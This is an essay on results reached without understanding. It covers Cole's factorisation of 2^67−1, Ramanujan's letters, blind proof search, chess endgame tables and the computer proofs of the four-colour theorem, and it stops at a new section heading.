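# Solutions without understanding: computer proofs, blind search and results nobody grasps

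## What it means to solve a problem without understanding it

It is possible to solve a problem without understanding the solution, though people usually expect the two to go together. A guess can be right. A computer can work through every case of a theorem, a group of people can complete a proof that none of them knows in full, and AI systems now write proofs that other programs check before any mathematician has followed the argument. Such cases matter to mathematicians and philosophers because they bear on what a proof is for, and to everyone else because people act on results they cannot explain. They also occurred before computers, and one example, a piece of arithmetic from 1903, is small enough to examine in full.

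### Cole's factorisation

On 31 October 1903 Frank Nelson Cole, a professor at Columbia University, presented a paper to the American Mathematical Society about the number 2^67 − 1. The French friar Marin Mersenne had listed it in 1644 among the numbers of this type that he took to be prime. Cole (1903), in *On the Factoring of Large Numbers*, showed otherwise:

2^67 − 1 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287

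According to a famous story, Cole walked to the blackboard, worked out 2^67 − 1 by hand, multiplied the two factors, got the same number and sat down to applause without saying a word. Asked later how long the search had taken, he supposedly answered "three years of Sundays". The historian Leo Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, traces both details to a single unreliable author, Eric Temple Bell, and notes that Cole's published text contains much more than the two calculations. But the story is plausible in one respect, because an audience needs only the multiplication to be sure that the factors are correct.

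Cole used number theory to narrow his search for the factors. Suppose a prime q divides 2^67 − 1. By Fermat's little theorem, q also divides 2^(q−1) − 1. The exponents e for which q divides 2^e − 1 are exactly the multiples of the smallest such exponent. That smallest exponent must be 67, because 67 is prime and q cannot divide 2^1 − 1 = 1. So 67 divides q − 1, and because q is odd, 134 divides it too. Every factor is therefore one more than a multiple of 134, and ProofWiki's *Composite Mersenne Number/Examples/M67* gives Cole's smaller factor in this form, as 2 × 1,445,580 × 67 + 1. Cole deduced from similar facts that each factor had to leave a remainder of 1 or 1,207 when divided by 1,608.

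That still leaves about 240,000 candidates up to the smaller factor. Cole sifted the first sixteen million natural numbers, found nothing and changed his method. He tried to write the number as a difference of two squares, x² − y², because any such difference factors into (x − y)(x + y). The possible remainders of x on division by 5, 7, 13 and a few other numbers limited it to 48 arithmetic progressions. He sifted again in one of these, x = 1,323,536,760t + 1,160,932,384, and found t = 287, which gives the two factors.

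The search used plenty of theory, but the theory fixes only the form of these two numbers, not their values. Nobody can say why the multiplier is 1,445,580 rather than one of its neighbours, except that the division leaves no remainder, and there may be no better reason.

### A verdict without factors

Mathematicians had doubted Mersenne's claim before Cole. Dickson's *History of the Theory of Numbers* (1919) credits the French mathematician Édouard Lucas with proving in 1876 that 2^67 − 1 is composite, meaning that it has factors other than 1 and itself, though Lucas did not find any.

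Fermat's theorem can show that a number has factors without finding any of them. If p is prime, then p divides 2^p − 2. For example, 2^15 − 2 is 32,766, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 15. So 15 is not prime, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 3 and 5. Lucas's test was much sharper but works similarly. It determines whether a number is prime by checking whether it divides another specified number, which is usually enormous.

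Anyone who doubted such a verdict had to repeat the work. Lucas tested 2^127 − 1 by moving pawns on a board of 127 × 127 squares, which took him between 170 and 300 hours by the estimate Corry gives. He did the calculation once and kept no permanent record of the many partial results. Another mathematician confirmed in 1914 that the number is prime, as Lucas had said. But Lucas also declared 2^89 − 1 composite "after long calculations", and an American, R. E. Powers, showed in 1911 that it is prime. Archibald cites this error in *Mersenne's Numbers* as an example of how unreliable Lucas's statements could be. Corry finds Lucas's remarks on 2^67 − 1 unclear and even contradictory, and sees no evidence that decides how soundly Lucas had settled the question.

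Cole's factors removed the need to trust anybody. They are an early example of a *certificate*, a record that is produced along with a result and lets a simple program or a patient person confirm that result independently.

### Finding, checking and grasping

A *solution* is a correct answer to a problem together with whatever shows that it is correct, whether or not anyone understands it. The *producer* is the person or process that proposes the solution, and the *checker* is the person or process that tests it. Cole was the producer in 1903, and anyone who multiplies the factors is a checker.

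Checking an answer can take far less work than finding it, because the checker starts with one candidate, while the producer has to search for it among all the others. The gap remains when machines do the work. A modern computer factors Cole's number in a few seconds, as MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole* notes, but larger numbers can take far longer. In 1997 a team led by Samuel Wagstaff at Purdue University used about 100,000 computer hours to split a 167-digit number into two factors of 80 and 87 digits. A computer can multiply those factors back together in a tiny fraction of a second.

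Whether the gap is unavoidable is an open question. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* describes it as the question of whether there are problems whose answers a computer can check quickly but cannot find by any feasible method. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin posed it independently in 1971. Many problems seem to be of this kind, but nobody has proved that any of them is. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof in November 2026 of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue that complexity theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the main question. In practice, people rely on the gap whenever they accept an answer they could not have found.

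A successful check doesn't show whether whoever produced the answer understood anything, and this matters more for what follows than how much work the check takes. The product of Cole's factors is the same whether he reasoned his way to them, guessed them or copied them from a machine. The checker doesn't need to understand prime numbers either, only how to multiply.

To *grasp* a result, or understand it, is to see why it holds well enough to explain it, adapt it to new cases, and say what would change if the conditions changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of car mechanics, who can make sense of unfamiliar engines and predict how altering one part will affect the others. We can do all three with the rule about factors of 2^67 − 1. The argument above explains it. The rule also applies to other prime exponents. For instance, 2^11 − 1 is 23 × 89, and both factors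 are one more than a multiple of 22. Someone who had only memorised the rule could not predict what happens when the exponent is not prime, but anyone who follows the argument can point to the step that fails. For example, 2^9 − 1 is 7 × 73, and 7 is not one more than a multiple of 18, because the smallest exponent n for which 7 divides 2^n − 1 is 3 instead of 9.

People can fake these signs of understanding for a while, so the signs work better as a set of questions than as a single test. They also come in degrees. Cole understood his method and the form of the factors, but he could explain no better than his audience why the factors are those two numbers.

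*Insight* means finding the idea that makes a problem solvable. Lucas had one when, instead of asking which numbers divide the number under test, he asked which numbers it divides. This made it possible to test numbers far too large for trial division. According to Corry, however, Lucas published several successive proofs of one of the theorems behind his method, each mistaken in its own way, and a correct proof came only in 1913. He therefore lacked something that grasp might seem to require. He still plainly knew a great deal about why his tests worked, so it would be too strong to say that he lacked understanding. But his case leaves open the possibility that an idea can make a problem solvable before anyone fully grasps why. It is much harder to say whether insight can occur with no grasp at all.

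### Two things people want from a proof

A factorisation is easy to check because the certificate is short. Most mathematical claims cover infinitely many cases, and what shows them to be correct is a proof. With proofs, too, it is possible to check everything and still miss the point. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, illustrates this with a fact that the Greek mathematician Diophantus noticed. Both 5 and 13 are sums of two squares (2² + 1² and 3² + 2²), and so is their product: 65 = 7² + 4². This always works, and one line of school algebra proves it:

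(a² + b²)(c² + d²) = (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)²

Anyone can multiply out both sides and confirm that they agree, but few readers will come away knowing why they agree or how anybody thought of the right-hand side. The reason is clearer with complex numbers, which include a number i whose square is −1. Multiplying a + bi by a − bi gives a² + b², called the norm of a + bi, so a sum of two squares is a norm. The norm of a product is always the product of the norms, so multiplying two sums of two squares has to give another. This version takes slightly more preparation, but it also suggests a generalization, because the same reasoning with the square root of −2 in place of i proves the matching fact for numbers of the form a² + 2b².

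The French mathematician Henri Poincaré, whom Avigad quotes, pointed out more than a century ago that most people who want to understand a proof want more than confirmation that each step is correct. They also want to know why the steps come in that order and not in another.

An *intelligible proof* is one whose ideas a trained human reader can follow, explain and reuse. A proof is *surveyable* if a human reader can go through it and take it in as a whole. A *formal proof* is written in a logical language and makes every step explicit, including the many that a human author would skip, so that a program can check it without understanding it. Mathematicians write and check formal proofs in software called a *proof assistant*. Lean is the one that comes up most often in recent work. A proof assistant's kernel, a small core program, accepts or rejects each logical step.

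A proof can be both formal and intelligible, or at least have an intelligible version alongside it. De Toffoli and Duede observe in *After Math* (2026) that for most of history, nobody could have produced an enormous logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. (They use the word "solution" more narrowly than we do above, only for answers that come with an intelligible proof.) AI has weakened this link between producing a proof and understanding it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. It also released a Lean version of the proof. *The Wandering Must Continue* (2026) points out that mathematicians can have every reason to trust such a formal proof without having an illuminating account of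 the mechanism.

### Where understanding might sit

It is tempting to conclude from such a case that a problem has been solved with no understanding at all. That moves too fast, because the producer is only one of the places where understanding might sit. There are at least five:

- the producer of the solution
- the designers of the producer, if it is a machine or a procedure
- the earlier work on which the producer draws
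- the checker
- the community that later uses the result

Checking Cole's factorisation takes no understanding, since a pocket calculator can do it. Finding it took both Cole's understanding and that of earlier mathematicians, as he used techniques that went back to Adrien-Marie Legendre, a century before. Thirty years after Cole, the American mathematician D. H. Lehmer completed the factorisation of 2^79 − 1 with a machine he had built to sift candidates. Archibald credits the factors to Lehmer, which seems right, although the machine that went through the candidates understood nothing. The understanding lay with Lehmer, who knew why sifting by remainders works, and with the number theorists before him.

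AI systems make the sorting harder. Their designers know how to train them but may not know why a particular proof works. A system may also be *opaque*, meaning that a person cannot follow its steps or that its workings do not explain its output. But this does not show that the system itself lacks understanding. Avigad treats understanding as a matter of abilities, and on that view it does not matter in principle whether they belong to a student, an algorithm, a neural network or a whole research community. If a machine could explain a result, adapt it and answer "what if" questions about it, there would be a serious case that it understood the result. The same case could not be made for *blind search*, which generates candidates without regard to why they might work and keeps those that pass a test.

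The understanding behind a solution may lie in earlier work, where it is easiest to overlook. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, stresses that the training data of AI tools comes from theories that people built and rebuilt over centuries. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) likewise traces AI-generated proofs to mathematicians, models, formal libraries and institutions. This complicates any claim that a machine's solution involved no understanding. It does not settle the matter, because people can understand the work behind a result without understanding the result itself, as Legendre understood remainders without knowing Cole's factors.

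The research community is often the last to understand a solution, if it ever does. Tao calls the work of turning a correct but puzzling result into something people understand *digestion*, and he expects AI to produce proofs faster than mathematicians can digest them. He reports that a public database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, and that some submitters say they are not qualified to verify them.

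Can a correct breakthrough occur when understanding is missing from all five places? And what would that mean for the people who rely on the result? They can learn that it is true from a trustworthy source, as a traveller can learn from someone else that the train leaves at 4:15. Understanding is harder to pass on, and if nobody understands the result, they have no one to ask when conditions change.

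## Lucky guesses, exhaustive enumeration and lookup tables

The simplest way to be right without understanding is to guess. If someone in 1903 had guessed that 193,707,721 divides 2^67 − 1, Cole's audience could have confirmed it as easily as they confirmed his result.

Almost all philosophers deny that such a guess is knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* gives the example of Dylan, a card player who likes jacks and therefore believes that the top card of a shuffled 32-card deck is the jack of hearts. He is right, but he didn't know it, because he had one chance in 32. The philosopher Duncan Pritchard calls a true belief lucky if it would have been false in most similar situations where the person formed it in the same way. In his own *Epistemic Luck*, he explains that people want to exclude such beliefs from knowledge because knowledge is an achievement that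 someone can take credit for, and luck undermines the credit.

Once the dealer turns the card over, Dylan sees the jack of hearts, and his belief no longer depends on luck. Likewise, someone who guesses a factor can be sure of it after doing the division, because a wrong guess would have left a remainder. The guesser was lucky only in having the right candidate to test. So a guess becomes a solution only once someone has checked it, though the guesser still has no idea why that number works.

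Someone with good reasons for a belief can still be right by luck. Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a person can reason carefully from a false but well-supported belief to a conclusion that happens to be true. Something similar happens in mathematics when an invalid proof leads to a true theorem. The most famous letters in the history of mathematics contain several examples.

### Ramanujan's letters

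On 16 January 1913 Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the Madras Port Trust, sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy pages of formulas without proofs. Hardy sorted them into known results, curiosities and results that seemed new and important, and asked for proofs (MacTutor's *8th February* quotes his reply). Ramanujan was wary of explaining his methods because under his theory 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equals −1/12, and he expected Hardy to direct him to the lunatic asylum. He instead asked Hardy to verify the results and, if they held up, to grant that "there may be some truths in my fundamental basis". Hardy printed the exchange in the obituary he wrote for Ramanujan, *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921).

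Ramanujan was arguing from how often his formulas were correct, and I think the argument is good, though limited. Wrong formulas vastly outnumber right ones, so a person who keeps writing down intricate identities that turn out to be correct is not guessing. Most of Ramanujan's were correct. He could also do some of what grasp requires. He presented one result on continued fractions as a special case of a second, the second of a third, and the third of a general theorem.

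Ramanujan's work on prime numbers, however, went badly. He believed he had a formula for the number of primes below any given number, with negligible error. Hardy judged this work "definitely wrong". The leading terms were right, but Ramanujan had reached them by invalid methods, and his approximations were much less close than he supposed. *Ramanujan's Theory of Prime Numbers* (Berndt, 1994) follows Hardy in tracing some of the trouble to one false assumption about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how irregularly the primes fall. Ramanujan took all these zeros to be real numbers, but infinitely many of them are not. When Hardy objected, Ramanujan replied in *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy* that he disagreed and that any missing terms would be very small.

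Another of his false formulas shows how far a hit rate can mislead. It concerns the power series for

1/(1 − 2x + 2x^4 − 2x^9 + …)

Ramanujan claimed that the coefficient of x^n is the whole number nearest to

(1/4n) × (cosh(π√n) − sinh(π√n)/(π√n))

where cosh and sinh are standard functions built from exponentials. This gives the right coefficient for every n from 1 to 19. At n = 20 the expression is about 7,336.52, which rounds to 7,337, but the coefficient is 7,336. Hardy called the claim "quite untrue" and also extremely interesting. Anyone testing it by hand might well have stopped before the twentieth case. But a formula that misses by one in seven thousand is hardly a random guess either.

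A reliable hit rate is evidence that a producer's methods work over the range people have tested, but it doesn't show where they stop working. Ramanujan couldn't tell where his own methods stopped working for the primes, and this was a real gap in his understanding. His ability to generalise his results and see how they were related is better evidence that he understood much more than he could prove.

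The mathematician Emily Riehl, in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* (2025), imagines receiving a letter like Ramanujan's today. If it contained formal proofs, a proof assistant could check them, and Riehl would need to understand only the terms in each theorem's statement. This wouldn't have helped Hardy, because Ramanujan's letter to him contained no proofs. But once a program can recognise a proof, it is possible in principle to find theorems without someone like Ramanujan.

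### Listing every proof

A formal proof is a finite string of symbols, so a program can look for one like this:

1. Fix the statement to prove.
2. Generate every string of one symbol, then every string of two symbols, and so on, in alphabetical order within each length.
3. Run the proof checker on each string.
4. Stop at the first string that is a proof of the statement.

If the statement has a proof, the program will eventually reach it, because every proof has a finite length. This takes no insight, since the program goes through the same strings in the same order whatever the theorem is. It will find one of the shortest proofs, although a short proof can be hard to follow.

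If the statement has no proof, the program runs forever, and nobody watching can tell whether it is about to stop. A program that also looks for a disproof will stop if the statement can be disproved, but some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that every consistent formal system has such statements if it includes enough arithmetic and its proofs can be checked mechanically.

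Whoever designed the logic should know why its rules never lead from truths to falsehoods, and someone has to state the theorem, but none of these people needs any idea why the theorem is true.

Checking every possible string in search of a proof would take far too long. With 50 symbols, there are 50^1000, or about 10^1699, strings of 1,000 characters. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe had checked a billion billion strings per second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked fewer than 10^116. A thousand characters is less than a page, while formal proofs of research results often run to thousands of lines.

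### Levin's universal search

Leonid Levin, who also posed the P versus NP question, found a more efficient way to search blindly. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, he considered problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed answer. He stated that every such problem has an algorithm that is as fast as any possible algorithm, up to a constant factor and a small added term.

His method goes through programs that might produce an answer, instead of going through the answers themselves. The blog post *Searching for Bobby Fisher* describes how it works. The search runs all possible programs, and a program that is l bits long gets a share of the time proportional to 2^(−l). Each extra bit therefore halves a program's share. Whenever a program prints something, the checker tests it. Suppose some program of length l finds a correct answer in T steps, and checking the answer takes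 C steps. That program needs T + C steps and gets roughly one step in every 2^l, so the whole search takes about

2^l × (T + C)

steps. It may finish sooner, if another program gets there first.

The factor 2^l depends on the length of the program, not the size of the problem. A program for factoring numbers is equally long whether the number has twenty digits or two thousand. So however large the problem, Levin's search is slower than the best program by at most the same fixed factor, even if nobody has thought of that program. If P equals NP, then Levin's search is already a fast way to find any answer that is quick to check. People could run it without knowing which of its programs found the answer or why that program succeeded.

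In practice the constant makes the search useless. A program of 100 characters, at eight bits each, is 800 bits long, and 2^800 is about 7 × 10^240. If the program takes one second by itself, the search takes about 10^240 seconds to get the same answer. This is still far faster than listing proofs, if a 100-character program happens to generate the 1,000-character proof.

The constant also roughly measures how much prior knowledge shortens the search. Knowing one bit of the program in advance halves the search, and knowing twenty bits cuts it by a factor of about a million. Cole's rule about remainders reduced the numbers he had to try by a factor of about 800, equivalent to knowing nearly ten bits. Practical methods such as evolutionary search and search guided by an AI model also depend on cutting the number of candidates.

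### Block's lookup table

A machine can avoid searching for an answer if all the answers are stored beforehand. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used this idea against the view that a machine is intelligent if it is disposed to respond sensibly to whatever anyone types. He argued that how the machine produces its responses also matters, and that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation even though only one of them was intelligent.

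Block's example relies on a fact explained in Wikipedia's *Blockhead (thought experiment)*: a conversation of fixed length can contain only finitely many different sentences. Suppose that programmers list every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds one that begins with all three lines so far. The machine will pass any test that lasts an hour. Block thinks the only intelligence involved is the programmers'.

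Nobody could build this machine. Even if the judge had only a thousand remarks to choose from at each turn, thirty turns would require 10^90 entries. Block replied, in a passage quoted in *The Mind as Computer*, that the machine needs only to be "logically possible", because his opponents were making a claim about the concept of intelligence. Others accept that the machine is unintelligent but disagree about why. Ben-Yami's *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) argues that the reason is its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

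Block's machine matters to anyone who treats understanding as a set of abilities, as Avigad does. For an hour, it could explain a theorem, adapt it and answer "what if" questions about it. A defender of this view can reply that the machine lacks the relevant abilities, because understanding extends to new questions without limit, while the machine can't answer any once the hour is up. That seems right to me, but no test of fixed length can detect the difference, since a machine with a longer list would pass it. This is a reason to ask how a producer gets its answers as well as how many are correct.

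### Chess endgames

Chess has real lookup tables for endgames. Each lists every position with a given set of pieces and the result under perfect play, often with the number of moves to mate. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, credits Richard Bellman with the modern method of building them in 1965 and describes it as "unmoving" pieces from checkmate positions.

To find White's wins, a program first marks all positions in which Black is checkmated. It then marks every position in which White can move to a marked position, and every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to one. It repeats this until it finds nothing new to mark. White can force mate from the marked positions. The program does the same for Black, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions with fewer pieces, which smaller tables already cover. A second program can check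 the result by comparing each position's entry with the entries for positions one move away.

There are about 40,000 positions to consider for king and queen against king, and about 424 trillion for seven pieces. According to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*, generating a full set of seven-piece tables took five months on two machines.

Some of the results contradicted what experts had believed for centuries. Stiller recounts that in 1634 the Italian player Salvio judged queen against two bishops to be a general draw. This view stood until the 1980s, when the computer scientist Ken Thompson's tables revealed wins of up to 71 moves. Friedrich Amelung, a Latvian player, thought that two knights had no hope against a rook and bishop. Max Euwe, a mathematician and former world champion, wrote in 1940 that this seemed to be untrue, but Stiller's program found that the stronger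 side wins about 95 per cent of the positions. Some of those wins take more than 200 moves, and Amelung can hardly have worked them out. As with Ramanujan, it is hard to say how far he understood the problem and how far he was lucky.

*Can We Solve Chess One Day* (2010) mentions that Thompson described using the tables as "playing chess against God". The longest known seven-piece win takes 549 moves. It starts with a queen and pawn against a rook, bishop and knight, and ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) notes that White promotes the pawn to a knight after only six moves. Both kings then wander across the board, and an experienced player comparing positions a hundred moves apart cannot see that White has made progress. Grandmasters understand such moves little better than beginners do. The only available explanation for a move is that the alternatives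 take longer or fail to win.

Chess endgame tables are always right within their range, as Ramanujan was not, but they contain nothing that would help if the rules changed. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. This turns many of the long wins into draws, and a table that ignores the rule still lists them as wins. The programmers understand the method well enough to change the program and run it again, but that understanding doesn't tell them why White wins a particular position.

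People can still learn from the tables. The grandmaster John Nunn based several endgame books on them. For the 549-move win, though, an understanding of why White wins seems to be missing from all five places where it might be found. A result can therefore be correct without anyone understanding it, in practice as well as in principle, and in chess such a result has overturned a verdict some 350 years old.

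Solving seven-piece chess endgames by enumeration is a long way from making a breakthrough in mathematics. The number of seven-piece positions is finite and just small enough for a computer to go through them all. An eighth piece multiplies that number by about ninety, and a game of chess starts with 32. Listing all possible proofs would eventually find one for every theorem that has one, but there are far too many candidates to check, even for a proof of less than a page. So when a search does produce an important new theorem, something must have made the search much smaller, and that may well have been somebody's understanding.

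## Proofs that work by checking every case

An impossibly large search becomes possible if someone proves that a small part of it decides the rest. Mathematicians used this approach to settle the four-colour problem, which is whether four colours are always enough to colour a flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. (Each country must be in one piece, and countries that touch only at a point do not count as neighbours.) There are infinitely many maps, so nobody can try them all. Mathematicians took more than a century to reduce the question to a finite list of cases, and in 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois worked through such a list with a computer.

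### Kempe's proof and its flaw

Francis Guthrie asked in 1852 whether four colours are enough for every map, after noticing that they were enough for the counties of England. Alfred Kempe, a barrister who had studied under the mathematician Arthur Cayley, published a proof in 1879. As Wilson (2016) explains in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, Kempe supposed that some map needs five colours and considered one with as few countries as possible. Four colours are then enough for any map with fewer countries, and he set out to show that they are enough for this map too, which would contradict the assumption.

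Kempe needed to consider only maps in which exactly three countries meet at each corner. A formula by Leonhard Euler implies that countries in such a map have slightly fewer than six neighbours on average, so at least one country has at most five. Kempe removed that country, coloured the rest of the map with four colours and tried to put the country back.

If the removed country has two or three neighbours, a colour is left for it. Four neighbours may use up all the colours, say red, blue, green and yellow in order around the gap. Kempe then looked at the chain of red and green countries that starts at the red neighbour. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbour, he could swap red and green throughout the chain, which turns the red neighbour green and frees red. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it forms a closed loop with the gap, and the loop separates the blue neighbour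 from the yellow one. The chain of blue and yellow countries that starts at the blue neighbour can't cross this loop, so Kempe could swap the two colours in that chain and free blue.

Five neighbours are harder. Suppose their colours are red, blue, green, blue and yellow, in that order. If no red-green chain joins the red neighbour to the green one, or no green-yellow chain joins the green neighbour to the yellow one, a single swap is enough. If both chains exist, Kempe made two swaps. The red-green chain cuts the first blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so he turned that blue neighbour yellow. The green-yellow chain cuts the second blue neighbour off from the red one, so he turned that blue neighbour red, which left blue free.

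Either swap would be valid by itself, but the walls can cross because both contain green countries. The first swap may then turn some yellow countries in the second wall blue, which can let the second swap spread through the gap and recolour the red neighbour as well. Percy Heawood pointed out the error in 1890, eleven years after Kempe's paper.

Heawood also noticed that Kempe's method does prove that five colours are enough. The only difficulty is a country whose five neighbours all have different colours, and a single swap deals with it, as it does for four neighbours. The argument fits on a page, and anyone who follows it can explain why four colours are harder, because some countries may then need two swaps, which can interfere with each other. Like Lucas, Kempe had an idea that made a problem solvable, but he did not fully understand how widely it applied. All the later correct proofs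 of the four-colour theorem use his chains.

### Unavoidable sets and reducible configurations

Kempe's proof had two parts, and so does every later one. He first gave an *unavoidable set*, a list of arrangements, or *configurations*, at least one of which occurs in every map. His were single countries with two, three, four or five neighbours. He then tried to show that each was *reducible*, meaning that any four-colouring of the rest of the map can be extended to it, after swapping some colours if necessary. A smallest counterexample can't contain a reducible configuration. So to prove the theorem, it is enough to find an unavoidable set in which every configuration is reducible. Kempe's proof failed because he did not show that the pentagon, a country with five neighbours, is reducible.

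Mathematicians therefore tried to replace the pentagon with larger configurations. In 1913 G. D. Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. The ring of six countries around it can be coloured in 31 ways, not counting renamings of the colours. Sixteen of these colourings extend directly to the diamond, and Kempe's swaps convert the other fifteen into ones that extend. A patient person can check this by hand, but the number of colourings roughly triples with each country added to the ring, and a ring of fourteen has 199,291.

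To prove that a set is unavoidable, mathematicians use a method called *discharging*, which the German mathematician Heinrich Heesch invented. Wilson illustrates it with a theorem that Paul Wernicke proved in 1904. If every country in a map has at least five neighbours, then somewhere a pentagon borders either another pentagon or a hexagon. Suppose this is false for some map:

1. Give each country with k neighbours a charge of 6 − k, so that pentagons get 1, hexagons 0, heptagons −1 and so on. Euler's formula implies that the charges add up to 12.
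2. Let each pentagon pass one-fifth of a unit to each of its neighbours. By assumption, these all have at least seven neighbours themselves.
3. Pentagons and hexagons now have a charge of 0. A heptagon could have a positive charge only if at least six of its seven neighbours were pentagons, but then two of those would border each other. Larger countries started with even lower charges, and they stay negative for similar reasons.
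4. So no country has a positive charge, yet the total is still 12, which is impossible.

Heesch believed that a similar argument with a much longer list would prove the four-colour theorem. In lectures in 1948, which Haken attended as a student, Heesch estimated that there might be ten thousand configurations to check, and said he had checked five hundred at about one a day. He also learned to judge by eye whether a configuration was reducible, and was right at least 80 per cent of the time.

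### What the computer did

For each configuration, a program can begin by marking the colourings of the ring that extend inwards. It then marks each colouring from which some swap leads to a marked one, however the chains run through the rest of the map. It repeats this until it finds nothing new. If it has marked every colouring, the configuration is reducible. This is much like building a chess endgame table, with the unknown part of the map as the opponent. (The proofs of 1976 and 1997 also used a stronger version of the test, which first replaces the configuration with something smaller.)

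Appel and Haken started with 1,936 configurations and cut the number to 1,482, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). The computer work took about 1,200 hours. They did the discharging by hand, using 487 rules for moving charge, compared with one for Wernicke's theorem. Thomas's *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* quotes them as saying that a reader had to face 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages of microfiche.

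Robin Thomas, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders and Paul Seymour tried to verify all this, but soon gave up and decided to find their own proof. Their proof, published in 1997, has 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They used a computer for the discharging as well, and wrote out that part in about 13,000 lines that a person can read one at a time, but admitted that they lacked the persistence to check them all by hand. Gonthier's *Formal Proof* describes how he formalised the entire theorem by 2005 in the proof assistant Coq, and found some new mathematics because he had to make every step explicit.

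### Which parts people understood

Mathematicians understood the plan of the proof completely. They knew why a smallest counterexample cannot contain a reducible configuration, why the charges always add up to 12 and why the program's test for reducibility is sound. Much of this understanding predated the proof. In *the four color theorem*, Lipton (2009) recalls Haken saying that he and Appel "did the last 20 percent" and that earlier generations had done the rest.

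Thomas can give a geometric reason for only the first few of the 32 rules. He and his colleagues found the rest by trial and error, adding rules wherever the simpler scheme failed. Other rules would also have worked, and would have led to a different list. Nobody can show, without doing the calculations, that some finite list will work. The proof therefore explains why four colours suffice, but part of the explanation is that hundreds of separate calculations all happen to come out right. Thomas wrote that the theorem was "not yet fully understood".

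The newest proof is longer still. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) use more than 8,200 configurations, and remark that no human needs to look at them. Their program searched for parts of maps that contained no configuration on the list. When it found one, the team looked for a new configuration to add, and they continued until the program found no more. Earlier proofs guaranteed only one place in a map where a reduction is possible. Inoue and colleagues showed that the number of such places grows in proportion to the size of the map, and that some lie in "flat" regions, where every country has six neighbours and earlier researchers had not looked. This leads to a much faster way of colouring large maps. Mathematicians therefore learned more about maps from a proof with more unreadable cases than before. Carsten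 Thomassen, one of the team, told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof without a computer.

### A proof by logic solver

The four-colour proofs rely on a good deal of theory to produce their cases. A logic solver needs much less. It is a program that takes a list of yes-or-no conditions and determines whether they can all hold at once. A small problem shows how it reasons. Colour each number from 1 to 5 red or blue so that, whenever a + b = c, the three numbers do not all have the same colour. (The numbers a and b may be equal.)

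1. The colours are interchangeable, so let 1 be red.
2. Since 1 + 1 = 2, the number 2 must be blue.
3. Since 2 + 2 = 4, the number 4 must be red.
4. Since 1 + 4 = 5, the number 5 must be blue.
5. Since 1 + 3 = 4, the number 3 must be blue.
6. But 2 + 3 = 5, and all three are blue.

So nobody can colour the numbers from 1 to 5 in this way. Colouring 1 and 4 red and 2 and 3 blue works for the numbers from 1 to 4.

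A solver works similarly. It represents each number by a variable that is true for red and false for blue, and each equation by two conditions: at least one of its numbers is red, and at least one is blue. When only one way is left to satisfy a condition, the solver fills in the colour. In larger problems it often reaches a point where no colour is forced, so it tries one, follows the consequences and goes back if it meets a contradiction. After each contradiction, modern solvers also add a condition that prevents them from making the same combination of choices again.

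Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, used this method to prove that the positive whole numbers cannot be divided into two parts so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple. Such a triple is three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, that satisfy a² + b² = c². The numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be divided in this way, but those from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 for a solution to the problem.

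Heule and colleagues first made the problem smaller. If a number belongs to only one triple, that triple can be ignored, because the number can always be coloured last so that the triple has both colours. Removing the triple may leave other numbers in only one triple, so the program repeated the step until no such numbers were left. This left 3,745 numbers in 7,336 triples. The two colours are interchangeable too, so they halved the search by fixing the colour of the number 2,520, which occurs in the most triples. About 10^1127 colourings remained.

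They then used a method called *cube-and-conquer*. One solver split the problem into cases, or "cubes", each of which assumed colours for some of the numbers. It chose these numbers by trying out a colour and estimating how much that would simplify the remaining conditions. It produced exactly a million cubes, each with between 12 and 49 assumed colours. The same solver split these again into billions of smaller cases, and a second solver, better at finding short contradictions, refuted them. The computation took about two days on 800 processor cores, or some 35,000 hours of processor time.

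The first version of the search would have taken about 300,000 hours. Marijn Heule cut this by adjusting the numerical constants that control how the solver chooses its splits, which the paper calls "magic". His skill and understanding of solvers made the search much smaller, as understanding did in the four-colour proof, but apart from the list of triples, the search used no number theory.

### Two hundred terabytes

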